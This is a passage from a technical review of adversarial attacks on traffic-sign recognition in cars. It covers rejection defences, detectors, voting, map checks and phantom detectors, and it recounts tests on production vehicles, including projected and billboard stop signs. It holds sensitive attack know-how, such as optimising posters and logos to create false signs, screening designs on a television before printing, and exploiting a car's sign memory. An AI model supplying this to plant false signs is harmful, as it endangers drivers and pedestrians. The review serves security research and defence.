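| ALOE | 76.5% | 59.0% | 53.1% |
| HALO | 91.1% | 79.6% | 77.8% |

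ATOM uses a background class and trains on outside pictures that an attack has altered to make them more likely to be classified as known classes. It does as well as ordinary training when nobody attacks, and it gives some protection against altered outside pictures. But because it doesn't train on altered images of the known classes, an attacker can easily alter such an image so that ATOM rejects it. This would help someone hide a real sign on the road.

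HALO has the best balance of the four, but at an AUROC of 79.6%, an altered outside picture still looks more familiar than one from a known class in about a fifth of pairs. It also does worse on harder datasets. When the known classes were the 100 in CIFAR-100, its AUROC against altered pictures was 43.09% for pictures from CIFAR-10 and 57.91% for pictures of house numbers. The number of classes does not fully explain the drop.

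Rejection is probably easier with signs than with these photographs. With a budget of 1, ALOE accepted 0.66% of outside pictures when the known classes were German signs, but 53.99% when they were CIFAR-10 classes. The CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8 may therefore understate how well a sign classifier would reject outside pictures, at least those of scenes and textures.

An attacker without access to the model does less damage. In one HALO test with house numbers as the outside pictures, the AUROC was 95.03% without an attack and 81.66% under a white-box attack, in which the attacker has access to the model. Pictures altered to fool a different robust model reduced it only to 90.40%. An attack based on random changes and only the model's output reduced it to 89.70%.

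Queries alone can still be enough to fool an undefended system. Sehwag and colleagues attacked a commercial content moderation service that gave them only confidence scores. They got each of 30 harmless pictures labelled as each of four objectionable categories, using about 3,000 queries on average. However, the average confidence was 0.7, so a strict threshold would have stopped many of these pictures.

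### Why a printed logo is a different test

The attack budgets in these studies limit the change to each colour value, whereas the Princeton attack on logos penalises the total change. If the average change to a logo were spread evenly, it would fit within a budget of about 3 brightness steps. But the attack can change a single value by 0.3, or about 76 steps, and a classifier trained against a budget of 8 has not learned to resist changes that large.

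Custom signs are further outside the tested range. The attacker can use any colours inside the mask, so no budget applies. The protection that Sehwag and colleagues measured had already weakened badly when they doubled the budget. A generated advert also has no original to stay close to. Training on altered logos might still help against such objects if they resemble the training pictures, but a test with a small budget can't show whether it does.

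Printing makes these attacks harder. They change the pixels that the classifier receives, and a change of one or two brightness steps would hardly survive a printer, sunlight and a camera. A roadside attacker needs a larger change that works from many views, and must also keep the rejection score low in those views. None of the papers cited here tested ODIN, a distance score or a robustly trained background class against altered logos that had been printed and filmed. Sehwag and colleagues repeat the earlier road result for custom signs, but they describe no rejection method in that test.

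A low acceptance rate is also less reassuring when the attacker can choose among pictures. With ALOE on signs at a budget of 4, 16.10% of altered pictures pass. If each picture has an independent chance of passing, an attacker who tries ten has an 83% chance of getting at least one through. At a rate of 0.66%, the attacker would need about 105 pictures for an even chance. Getting a picture read as a particular sign would take more attempts, but a white-box attacker can make them all on a computer.

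## What the detection stage and later checks filter out

The sign detector discards most roadside objects before they reach the classifier. A car can then check the classifier's output against other frames, other models, a map or the surrounding scene. These filters use information other than the classifier's confidence in a single frame, so whether an altered logo passes depends on what each filter measures.

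### A detector that accepts any disc

Sitawarin and colleagues built a detector for round signs only, which searches the edges in a frame for circles with the Hough transform. A circle with centre $(a, b)$ and radius $r$ consists of all points $(x, y)$ for which

$$(x-a)^2 + (y-b)^2 = r^2$$

Each edge point adds one vote to every combination of $a$, $b$ and $r$ that satisfies the equation, and the program reports a circle for each combination with enough votes.

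Circle detection filters out most of a street scene. Trees, brick walls and rectangular billboards have plenty of edges, but few of those edges lie on one circle. The detector also tends to miss discs, including real signs, that are faint, distant or seen from the side. A disc seen from the side appears as an ellipse, so the votes from its edge scatter.

Almost any other disc passes, including a round logo printed on a rectangular billboard, because the detection stage counts votes only for the rim. An attacker who alters a logo changes what is inside the rim, so the attack on the classifier needs no extra term for the detection stage.

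### How a learned detector rejects background

Faster R-CNN learns what to ignore from the same street pictures that teach it what to find. In the original training recipe, a candidate box counts as an object if its IOU with a labelled object is above 0.7, and as background if its IOU with every labelled object is below 0.3. Training skips most of the boxes in between. It samples 256 boxes per picture, at least half of them normally background, and minimises this loss for each:

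$$-\big[\,o \log p + (1 - o) \log (1 - p)\,\big]$$

Here $p$ is the network's objectness score, and $o$ is 1 for an object and 0 for background. A background box with a score of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, whereas one with a score of 0.1 adds 0.1, so training lowers the scores of background boxes. The second module then chooses between the named classes and a background class. Every unlabelled part of a street photograph is an example of background, so nobody has to collect pictures for that class.

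YOLO rejects boxes based on the product of two numbers. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes how the second version, YOLO v2, divides a frame into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 in all. In the paper's experiments, the program discarded a box if the confidence that it held an object, multiplied by the probability of its most likely class, was below 0.1. If a logo gets a stop sign probability of 0.95 but a box confidence of only 0.05, the product is 0.0475 and YOLO v2 reports nothing. A closed-set classifier with the same class probability would report a stop sign with 95% confidence.

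Rejecting logos at the detection stage is a form of open-set recognition, and it depends on the background examples the network saw in training. Most background boxes show road, sky or wall. If one in 10,000 framed a round logo (an invented figure), and training used 128 background boxes per picture, the network would see such a logo about once in 78 pictures, so it would learn little about logos. When a design appears in no training picture, the detector's confidence in its box comes from what the network learned from other examples, as does the classifier's confidence.

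Many of the detectors in attack research were trained on COCO, where round speed limit signs count as background. A car's detector has to accept round signs, so it should reject round logos less often than these research detectors do.

### Whether detectors resist altered signs

In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether attacks on sign classifiers mattered for detectors. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on photographs and videos of stop signs that Eykholt and colleagues had altered to fool a classifier. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

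Lu and colleagues gave several possible reasons. The classifier had received crops cut closely around the sign and resized to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes much of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to locate the sign itself and places its boxes inaccurately, so a pattern has to work in many positions within the box. It also gets more detail, because each cell of the original YOLO covers at least 64 by 64 pixels, and it can use the sign's surroundings. By this reasoning, the Princeton pipeline is easy to attack because its circle detector produces tight, centred crops.

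They claimed only that nobody had shown a printed pattern that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune. Their test couldn't establish more than that, because the signs had been made to fool a classifier. It measured whether the attack transferred to detectors, and a transferred attack is easier to resist than one aimed at the detector.

The group that had made the signs, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, replied within months. Their *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) reported stickers that fooled YOLO and transferred to Faster R-CNN. Their full paper the next year partly supports the argument about position, because the first patterns failed when the sign moved within the picture. The researchers then placed and rotated the sign at random during optimisation. Outdoors, the resulting poster on a stop sign hid the sign from YOLO v2 in 72.5% of frames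 and from Faster R-CNN in 40.2%.

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) attacked the Faster R-CNN detector directly. They optimised the attack over all the boxes that the detector's first module proposed, because several boxes can cover one object. They changed only the red part of the stop sign, then drove towards each printed sign at 8 to 24 km/h with a real stop sign beside it.

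| Label the attacker wanted | Frames | Read as a stop sign | Read as the wanted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 |
| Anything but a stop sign | 367 | 0 | 6 (as a bird) |

In the remaining frames, the detector reported nothing at the altered sign, but it found the genuine sign every time. A white-box attacker can therefore defeat a detector, although the altered signs transferred poorly to other detectors. Six of seven other detectors recognised the third sign as a stop sign in all 15 test photographs.

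These figures all come from real stop signs, so they don't measure how often an appearing attack succeeds. To hide a sign, an attacker has to push every box that covers it below the threshold, whereas a false sign needs only one box above it, which favours an attacker using a logo. But a detector already produces boxes around a stop sign, and it may not produce any around a logo until the attacker makes it do so. *ShapeShifter* also suggests that making a detector report a chosen label is harder than removing the true one. The first sign lost its true label in all but one frame, but the detector reported the chosen label, "person", in only 47% of frames.

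The 2018 paper by Eykholt and colleagues gives more direct evidence from a smaller experiment, which they call a creation attack. Their program first raises the box confidence to 0.2 and then focuses on raising the probability of "stop sign". Once that probability exceeds 50%, the product of the two is above 0.1 and YOLO v2 keeps the box. They stuck several copies of the printed pattern on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed from within three metres. YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The group calls the experiment preliminary, and success varied with the stickers' size, their surroundings and the camera's movement.

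Later posters and generated adverts worked from much farther away. *PHANTOM* (2025) describes distorted road art that makes YOLOv5 detect a vehicle where there is none, so the problem extends beyond signs. Training on background filters out ordinary objects well enough to be useful, but it doesn't stop somebody who optimises against the detector. A higher threshold would remove more false signs but also make real signs easier to hide.

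### Agreement across frames

A control system would generally act on a majority of predictions and not on a few frames, as Eykholt and colleagues point out. Suppose a car reports a sign when at least three of five frames agree. If the frames are independent, the rule has these effects:

| Share of single frames with the label | Chance that at least three of five agree |
|---|---|
| 90% (a genuine sign) | 99% |
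| 79% (the best creation video) | 93% |
| 25% (the worst creation video) | 10% |

The rule improves the reading of the genuine sign and removes most of the weak attack, but it hardly affects the strong one. The 10% chance of confirming the weak false sign applies to a single group of five frames, and an approaching car may collect 30 frames. With six separate groups, the chance that at least one confirms the false sign is 48%.

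Real frames are not independent, so these figures are only a guide.

### Several models voting

A car could run several classifiers and compare their answers. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, combined three networks of different designs: AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. The simplest rule they considered is majority voting among $T$ models:

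$$H(x) = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if more than } T/2 \text{ models choose } c_k \\ \text{no output} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They preferred weighted soft voting, which adds up the probabilities $g_{ij}(x)$ that each model $i$ gives to each class $j$:

$$G(x) = \arg\max_j \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i\, g_{ij}(x)$$

The weights $w_i$ reflect how dangerous each model's mistakes are. Misreading a speed limit of 20 as 70 counts as worse than confusing a school crossing with a cycle crossing. When the group altered images to fool the models, single networks lost much of their accuracy, while the combination lost less, especially with weighted soft voting.

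For logos, however, the preferred rule gives something up. In this invented example, three closed-set classifiers disagree about an unaltered logo:

| | Stop | Give way | No entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Model 2 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Model 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Majority voting gives no output, which is the right result. Soft voting with equal weights reports a stop sign, because some class always has the highest total. Gao and colleagues treat the missing answer as a drawback of majority voting, which it is when the input is a blurred real sign. Soft voting with a threshold on the average score could still classify blurred signs while rejecting the 0.40 average here.

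The two Princeton classifiers give a rough idea of how well requiring two classifiers to agree could work. Only 14.28% of the altered logos fooled the second classifier in digital tests, so at most that share would pass if a car reported only signs on which both agreed. This rule would lose at most 2.84% of benchmark signs, because the first classifier mislabels 1.50% of them and the second 1.34%.

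But the attacker had optimised those logos on the first classifier only. An attacker who knows both classifiers can add their losses together and search for a change that fools both, which is harder but still possible. Extra models help most when the attacker doesn't know them and the models don't all make the same mistakes.

### Maps and signed signs

A map check doesn't use the camera image, so nothing printed on a logo can influence it. *MobilBye* (2019) proposes building a database of traffic signs through a navigation app such as Waze, which a car could use to verify the signs its camera detects. A false 5 km/h limit on a motorway would then fail the check, however high the classifier's confidence. Sitawarin and colleagues also mention that satellite positioning, radar or lidar might show that a sign is false, but they left this for later work.

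A strict check against the map rejects every sign that isn't on it. If 2% of the signs on a road are new or temporary, the check rejects all of them, and those are the signs for which a car with a good map most needs its camera. A lenient check that accepts unmapped signs would also accept a logo. The designer could accept only plausible values, so that a car rejects 5 km/h on a motorway but accepts a roadworks limit of 60, but an attacker would then choose 60. If the map is updated from what cars report, a logo that enough cars misread could be added to it as a sign.

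*MobilBye* rates its other proposal as the most effective of its countermeasures. This is to print a QR code on every sign, containing the sign's type, its coordinates and a digital signature. A logo would have no valid signature, and a code copied from a genuine sign would contain the wrong coordinates. But until every existing sign has a code, cars would have to accept signs without one.

### Context, surface, light and depth

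GhostBusters checks whether a detected sign looks physically real. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues developed it in *Phantom of the ADAS* to detect "phantoms", pictures of signs and other objects that an attacker projects onto a surface or shows briefly on a digital billboard. Four small networks each examine one property, and a fifth combines their internal features into a decision. The last column of the table is an inference about logos, which the system was not built to catch.

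| Check | What the network receives | Why a projected sign stands out | A printed logo on a pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The surroundings, with the sign masked out | It may be in an odd place, such as on a tree | Probably passes, because signs stand on poles |
| Surface | The cropped sign in colour | Bricks or leaves show through | Uncertain: the board is smooth, but the design is unfamiliar |
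| Light | The brightness of each pixel | It emits light | Passes, because it reflects light as a sign does |
| Depth | Apparent movement between frames | It moves with the wall behind it | Passes, because it stands clear of the background |

The group recorded real signs on city streets at night and phantoms on nine different surfaces. It used about four fifths of the images for training and the other 5,108 for testing. GhostBusters detected 99.4% of the phantoms without a false alarm, compared with 97.6% for a single network. Across seven sign detectors, it reduced the attack's success rate from roughly 90% to below 1% on average. Checking one sign took 1.2 milliseconds on a desktop graphics processor.

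The test produced no false alarms, but if half the test images showed real signs, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 850. The test images also came from the same recordings as the training images, so there might be more errors in daylight, in rain or in another city.

The high detection rate can't be assumed to hold for logos, because two of the four checks look for physical properties that a printed board shares with a real sign. The context check is the most promising. The attack in *bAdvertisement* (2022), which hides sign-like shapes in printed advertisements, relies on commercial driver-assistance systems ignoring a sign's colour and surroundings. A context check could remove false signs on buses and billboards, which are the most convenient places for an attacker. It would do little about a logo mounted at the roadside at the usual height for a sign.

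### Filters that look for adversarial images

Ma and colleagues tested several existing defences against adverts they had generated. Three of these defences search the frame for suspicious areas before the detector labels anything. NAPGuard uses an additional detection model to find adversarial patches, SAC marks and covers them, and NutNet uses a generative model to find areas that differ from ordinary images.

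With NAPGuard, the attack still succeeded in 83% of cases, about as often as in the group's tests without a defence. It succeeded in 58% of cases with SAC and 44% with NutNet. However, the detector found only 4% of real signs with NutNet, compared with 97% with NAPGuard, so a car using NutNet would be eleven times as likely to report one of the false signs as to report a real one.

The group attributes this to how natural the generated images look. Patch filters learn to recognise noise-like patterns, which these adverts lack. A filter strict enough to remove the adverts also removes real signs, since both are flat boards with strong colours and simple shapes.

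ContraNet, another defence, compares what an image appears to mean with the features behind the network's label. It caught generated adverts without text but missed those with text, even when people could not read it. Ma and colleagues still think it is promising to have detectors give more weight to lettering, because people rely on it most. An attacker would then have to include the word "STOP", which people would notice.

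They also tried simple processing of the whole frame before detection, using JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, added noise and two kinds of smoothing. At high strength, all except reducing the colour levels weakened the attack somewhat, but none stopped it. Large shapes and colours survive such processing, so it works better against faint pixel changes than against a red board with the wrong word on it.

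### Two filters in series

Since every filter misses something, the natural step is to use several. Suppose a sign detector passes 5% of non-sign objects and a later check passes 10%. Multiplying the two suggests that 0.5% get through both, or 5 objects in 1,000. That is correct only if passing the first filter says nothing about an object's chances with the second. The general rule is

$$P(\text{passes both}) = P(\text{passes first}) \times P(\text{passes second} \mid \text{passed first})$$

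Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 objects are round boards on poles, and that both filters accept all 40 because they look like signs and are mounted like them. The numbers are invented, but the totals match the rates above.

| Objects | Number | Pass the first | Pass the second | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round boards on poles | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Everything else | 960 | 10 | 60 | about 1 |
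| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 100 | about 41 |

About 41 objects pass both filters, which is 81% of the 50 that pass the first and eight times as many as the multiplication predicts. An attacker also doesn't pick objects at random. A round board on a pole, for example, belongs to the first row of the table, where neither filter removes anything.

The Princeton custom signs may show the same effect. In digital tests, 29.44% of the 180 designs fooled the first classifier and 3.33%, or six designs, fooled the second. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, about two designs would be expected to fool both, but all six may have done so.

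Combining filters makes them much stronger only when they fail on different objects. The four GhostBusters networks do this fairly well for projected signs, with at least one disagreeing with the others on 90% of the images. Under eight white-box attacks, the committee was also far more accurate on average than any one of its members. This is partly because someone with a projector controls the pixels but not the depth of the wall. A printed board already has the right depth, so that advantage disappears. To find out how many altered logos a car would accept, a designer has to run the same logos through the whole chain and count those that pass every filter.

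## What production cars do with false signs

Carmakers don't publish the chain of filters inside their products, so outsiders can only put an object in front of a car and watch what the car displays or does. Several groups have done this, with about a dozen cars in all, but none tested a brand logo altered with the Princeton method. They used patches on real signs, generated images, altered speed limit signs and pictures of genuine signs, some of which are much closer to a logo than others.

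### Hiding real signs from four cars

The broadest test involved hiding signs rather than logos. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from a published list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30 from 2023, and the Hyundai Tucson from 2024. By agreement with the makers, they don't reveal which four they tested or which car produced which result. Two of the four recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, so one car did both.

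The researchers rebuilt three published attacks that use patches to hide a sign, and optimised each on YOLOv5 and on Faster R-CNN. Testing these on five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations. They then drove each car at 8 km/h across the roof of a parking structure towards the altered sign, starting about 50 metres away.

Two of the 30 combinations hid the sign, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other research models. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. One of the three attacks came from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, which had reported success against an unnamed production car, but it failed on all four cars here. One of the two successful attacks had transferred in under 20% of cases in its original paper, so a production system can be weaker than the models that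 researchers attack.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous, because it counts every car sold under five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four. They also ran each combination only three times, so an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as about 60%.

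### Three cars that kept a vanished sign in memory

Spatial memory is probably one reason for the low success rate. Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. They then drove past the spot where the sign had been.

Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory every time, even after a minute. These cars normally show a new speed limit only when they pass the sign, and in the test the icon appeared as they passed the spot where the sign had been. A stop sign stayed on the display until the car had passed its position. The fourth car, which recognises only stop signs, did not keep the sign in memory. Ordinary tracking software, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically keeps a lost object in memory for at most three seconds.

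Memory makes a stop sign harder to hide, because the car stores the sign after a single detection, so the attacker has to fool the car throughout the approach. An attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once, and the car then keeps the false sign even if every later frame shows what the object really is.

Wang and colleagues turned this into a formula. Let $d$ be the distance over which the system can detect a sign, $v$ the car's speed, and $t$ the shortest time the system needs to store a sign. The car covers $vt$ metres in that time, so an approach contains $d/(vt)$ chances to store the sign. Researchers usually measure an attack's success rate $f_i$ separately in $n$ ranges of distance. The estimated chance that the car ends up with a false sign is then

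$$\text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - f_i\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

For hiding, the attack has to succeed every time:

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

Suppose the approach has five segments, each long enough for the car to store one sign, and an attack has an independent 20% chance of success in each. A false sign appears if the attack succeeds in at least one segment, which has a probability of $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. A hiding attack with the same chance per segment must succeed in all five, which has a probability of $0.2^5$, or 0.03%.

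The formula also suggests that the rooftop test made hiding attacks unusually difficult. If a car needs one second to store a sign, a 50-metre approach contains about 22 chances to do so at 8 km/h and fewer than four at 48 km/h. An attack that hides the sign with 90% probability at each chance would succeed in about 9% of approaches at 8 km/h and 68% at 48 km/h. The low success rate on the roof therefore doesn't show that the same patches would fail in traffic, and it is even weaker evidence that a car would resist a false sign.

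### How far to trust the estimate

Multiplying the probabilities treats the segments as independent, but they aren't, because they share the same object, light and camera. If sunlight washes out a poster's colours at 25 metres, it probably does so at 20 metres too. In the extreme case, an attack works in either every segment or none. The 20% attack would then produce a false sign in 20% of approaches, and a hiding attack would also succeed in 20%. The true values probably lie between these and the values for independent segments, which for the false sign means between 20% and 67% of approaches.

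Appearing attacks have an advantage even if the segments aren't independent, because succeeding at least once can't be less likely than succeeding every time. The size of that advantage is uncertain because it depends on how the segments are related.

A second assumption matters more for logos. The formula treats the share of frames in which an attack works as the chance that the car stores the sign in that segment. That is reasonable if one frame is enough for the car to store the sign. But suppose the camera takes 20 frames per second and the car stores a sign only when it detects it in at least half of the frames in one second. If frames are independent, an attack that works in 20% of them has about a 0.26% chance of success in any one second. Over five seconds, the chance is about 1.3%, compared with 67% if one frame per second were enough. Spatial memory helps an attacker only after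 the false sign has passed any such rule applied before storage.

Nobody outside the companies knows these rules, so Wang and colleagues averaged over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds from 40 to 56 km/h. At 48 km/h with a storage time of 0.05 seconds, an attack has about 45 chances to succeed during a 30-metre approach, so even one with a 5% success rate would almost certainly produce a false sign. With a storage time of one second, there are only about two chances, and an attack with a 20% success rate would produce a false sign in 39% of approaches. The upper end of the range comes from the experiment with parked cars, which stored a sign that was visible for one second. The experiment didn't test shorter times.

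Wang and colleagues used this averaging to recalculate the success of Zhao and colleagues' two attacks, a noise poster that imitates a stop sign and patches that hide a real one. They filmed printed versions outdoors from up to 30 metres away.

| Attack and measure | White-box | Transfer to six other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, average over frames | 87.1% | 38.9% |
| Hiding, with memory | 45.1% | 12.4% |
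| Appearing, with memory | 87.6% | 64.2% |

In the white-box test, the hiding attack's per-frame success rate was about three times the poster's, but the poster does better once memory is taken into account. The 64.2% figure is more relevant to a roadside attack, because the attacker doesn't know the car's model, but it is an estimate for research detectors with an assumed memory and was not measured on a car.

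Memory also makes technical refinements to an attack less useful. Wang and colleagues added Zhao's nested pattern, which has separate parts for short and long range, to an older poster attack. This raised the average success rate per frame from under 70% to over 80%, but it raised the estimated success rate with memory only from 98.2% to 100%.

The same arithmetic applies to defences that rely on rejection. If a classifier rejects an altered logo in 90% of segments, and the five segments are independent, the car still stores a false sign in 41% of approaches. A test that counts rejected images one at a time will greatly overstate how well such a defence works in a car with memory.

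### Printed images that cars reported as signs

Ma and colleagues tested DiffSign, their generated images, on two unnamed cars from leading brands. One car couldn't recognise stop signs, so they made it report a 5 km/h speed limit instead. For the other, they chose the children-crossing warning sign. On a sunny afternoon, they drove each car past the printed image ten times per scenario, with the image either straight ahead or off to the side. A person in the back seat watched the dashboard and central screen, and a run counted as a success if the chosen sign appeared.

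It appeared in 97% of runs, which at ten runs per scenario probably means only one or two failures. After each run, the group drove the car away and checked that the system had cleared the sign from memory, so that one lucky detection wouldn't count as several successes.

The 97% can't be compared with the group's outdoor results for YOLOv5, which count single frames. A drive past the image succeeds if the car stores the sign once, and Ma and colleagues point out that even their weakest result, for the stop sign at night, could amount to 100% in a car that stores signs. The car tests add evidence that the attack transfers between systems, because the group optimised the images on a public detector and had no access to either car's software. The group acknowledges that two cars and two signs are a small sample, and Wang's hiding attacks give reason not to assume that the next model would behave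 the same way.

Sato and colleagues had earlier tested 11 of their Natural Denoising Diffusion images on a Tesla Model 3. They printed the images on ordinary paper, joined the sheets with transparent tape and showed them to the car's windshield cameras. The car's display showed a stop sign for eight of the 11. Some of the images were blue, purple or green, and some weren't octagonal, so a chance resemblance to real stop signs probably doesn't explain the result.

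They hadn't optimised the images against any detector, but they had picked the 11 for their high confidence scores on research detectors, particularly YOLOv5. The 73% therefore applies only to the best candidates. Wang and colleagues checked with the researchers and reported that each attack was tried only once. Sato and colleagues also found that the images worked less reliably when the distance changed, and concluded that they may not be an immediate threat to a fast-moving car.

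These two tests are the closest anyone has come to testing a false advert on a production car. Both kinds of image come from a generator that was set to produce a traffic sign, so many of them still look somewhat like one. A brand logo with slight colour changes would be a harder test.

### The Princeton method on a test track

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) at Harman International, an automotive supplier, tested the Princeton optimisation on a production car, though using altered speed limit signs. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, they kept the Princeton formula but made three changes. The program drew new random views at every step instead of reusing one set. It varied brightness by scaling it, which is closer to the effect of sunlight than adding a constant. It also penalised any colour other than grey, so that changes to a black-and-white speed limit sign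 would look like wear or sun damage.

The group expected fewer than 5% of their designs to fool an unknown car, and printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been slow and expensive. So they showed about 1,500 designs on a television, photographed them at 7 to 15 metres from many angles, and ran the photographs through a second classifier. About 100 designs fooled it in more than 90% of the views where it could read the original sign. They picked a few of these by hand and printed them.

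The car drove laps of a test track in Israel at 30 to 70 km/h while the researchers recorded the sign system's output from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the system, and those signs worked on almost every lap. The researchers counted a sign as successful whether it made the system report the wrong limit or freeze for about a minute. The printed designs had already survived two rounds of selection, so an attacker who printed designs at random would do much worse.

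The Princeton group's altered logos transferred poorly in digital tests. Morgulis and colleagues also expected poor transfer, but they got a usable success rate by filtering their altered speed limit signs on a television screen before printing them. An attacker could filter altered logos the same way, since the procedure isn't specific to speed limit signs. However, the car's detector would first have to accept the logo as a sign, which it easily does with an altered speed limit sign.

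### Which wrong signs one camera rejected

*Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, by Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, is a rare test of which signs a commercial system accepts and rejects. The researchers fitted a Renault Captur with the Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver-assistance camera that owners can add to a car, and drove at about 25 km/h towards a white screen. They projected speed limit signs onto the screen and varied one property at a time.

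The camera accepted the speed limit sign in every colour scheme tested, including plain black and white, but reported nothing when the speed limit was in a triangle, a rectangle, a star or any of four other outlines.

They also projected 21 numbers, most of which no real sign would show:

| Projected number | Displayed limit |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| 69 | 60 |
| 71 | 70 |
| 88 | 80 |
| 180 and 190 | 110 |
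| The other 15, including 0, 27, 43, 150 and 200 | None |

A closed-set classifier with no threshold would have labelled all 21 as some sign. The Mobileye rejected 15, so it evidently had a confidence threshold, a background class or some other form of rejection. It still read five wrong numbers as real limits, each sharing at least one digit with the number on the sign. A classifier that has learned to tell known limits apart would be expected to make such errors when shown something similar to one of them.

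The camera ignored colour, which gives an attacker more freedom, and a round logo has the outline it accepts. But it didn't report a speed limit for every image inside a circle, so an ordinary logo without digits would probably have produced no reading. The experiment covered one older product and tested no optimised images.

A projection of 100 milliseconds was enough for the camera to detect the sign, which supports the shorter storage times in Wang's estimate. In a final demonstration, the researchers mounted the projector on a drone and cast a 90 km/h sign onto a building in a city street with a limit of 30, and the display showed 90.

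### A stop sign inside a hamburger advert

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, used digital billboards instead of walls. They inserted a stop sign into the upper left corner of nine consecutive frames of a McDonald's advert from YouTube, so the sign was visible for half a second. A 42-inch television on a campus road served as the billboard. A Tesla Model X approached with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on and stopped in the middle of the road.

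According to Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, a news article about the work, a sign shown for 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, and one shown for an eighth of a second fooled the Mobileye. The researchers also wrote a program to find the parts of a video where a viewer is least likely to notice the sign.

The car braked for the inserted stop sign even though it was on a screen with a hamburger advert around it. The picture showed a genuine stop sign and the car labelled it correctly, so the experiment doesn't show that a classifier mistakes adverts for signs. A context check, like the one in GhostBusters, could have rejected the sign. Without one, the car could also accept an altered logo on the same billboard if the logo fooled the classifier.

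Charlie Miller, a security engineer at the self-driving company Cruise, objected in that article that lidar, which measures distance with laser light, would have made most truly autonomous cars immune. His objection is strong for a projected pedestrian, which has no depth, but weaker for a sign on a board, because the board is a solid object at the right distance and lidar can't read what is printed on it. Ben Nassi partly defended the Tesla's caution, arguing that a car that ignored everything its other sensors didn't confirm would eventually ignore a real hazard.

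### Accidental misreadings

Cars have also misread commercial signs with no attacker involved. In spring 2020, Tesla released a trial feature that slows the car for traffic lights and stop signs. An owner's video soon showed a Tesla treating a roadside Burger King sign as a stop sign. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot confuses Burger King for stop signs* reported that Burger King turned the mistake into an advertising campaign.

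The accounts differ on whether the car stopped. Business Insider describes it as slowing on a road with a 40 mph limit and then carrying on. The OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020), an entry in a register of AI incidents with an AI-generated summary, describes it as slowing and stopping, without any harm. The Next Web's *Burger King is exposing a Tesla Autopilot bug* (2020) was cautious about the campaign's version, reasonably, since the company profited from the story. All the accounts have the car slowing, but it is doubtful that it stopped.

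Even in the milder account, an unaltered logo affected how a car drove. Sitawarin and colleagues had argued that ordinary logos are harmless because classifiers label them inconsistently and with low confidence. This car evidently mislabelled the Burger King sign for long enough to begin braking. If it then carried on by itself, the label may have changed at closer range, which would partly fit their argument. That would also mean this Tesla could discard a detected stop sign before passing it, unlike the cars with spatial memory in Wang's test.

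In other reports, the objects looked more like real signs or lights. Business Insider describes a Tesla that always stopped at the same place, where a billboard showed a stop sign. As in the hamburger experiment, the system labelled the sign correctly, but the sign was out of context. The AI Incident Database's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Red Letters on Flag for Red Traffic Lights* records that in October 2020 a Model 3 mistook flags with the brand name "COOP" written vertically for traffic lights. Round red letters stacked on a flag resemble a traffic light, but a driver would not confuse the two.

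These cases come from owners who happened to film them, so they can't be used to estimate how often such mistakes occur. They also concern early versions of one maker's software. But they do show that a production car can misread an unaltered logo.

### From the icon to the brakes

In most of the car tests, a false reading made the car display an icon. Any further effect depends on which of the car's functions use the sign.

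The European Union has made one such function, intelligent speed assistance, compulsory. It compares the car's speed with the limit and prompts a driver who exceeds it. The requirement applies to new vehicle types from 6 July 2022 and to all new vehicles from 7 July 2024 (Council of the EU, 2021). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (European Commission, 2021) sets the technical requirements. A later consolidated text lists the permitted forms of feedback as a sound, a vibration, haptic feedback and control of the car's speed (European Commission, 2023). The European Commission stresses that the driver stays in full control of the speed.

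A false 5 km/h limit on a motorway would therefore normally cause a warning, which the driver would recognise as nonsense. A false limit that is too high could instead prevent a warning. If the system stores 90 km/h where the limit is 30, it would not warn a driver doing 60, and a driver who has come to rely on the warning may not notice its absence.

A map could catch some of these errors, but many cars may not use one. Wang and colleagues found evidence of sign recognition for 13 brands, and the manuals and websites of 12 of them mention only the camera. A draft of the European rules with edits by the ETSC, a road safety organisation, states that real signs should always take precedence over map data and other information. A car that applied this strictly would give a false sign precedence over correct map data.

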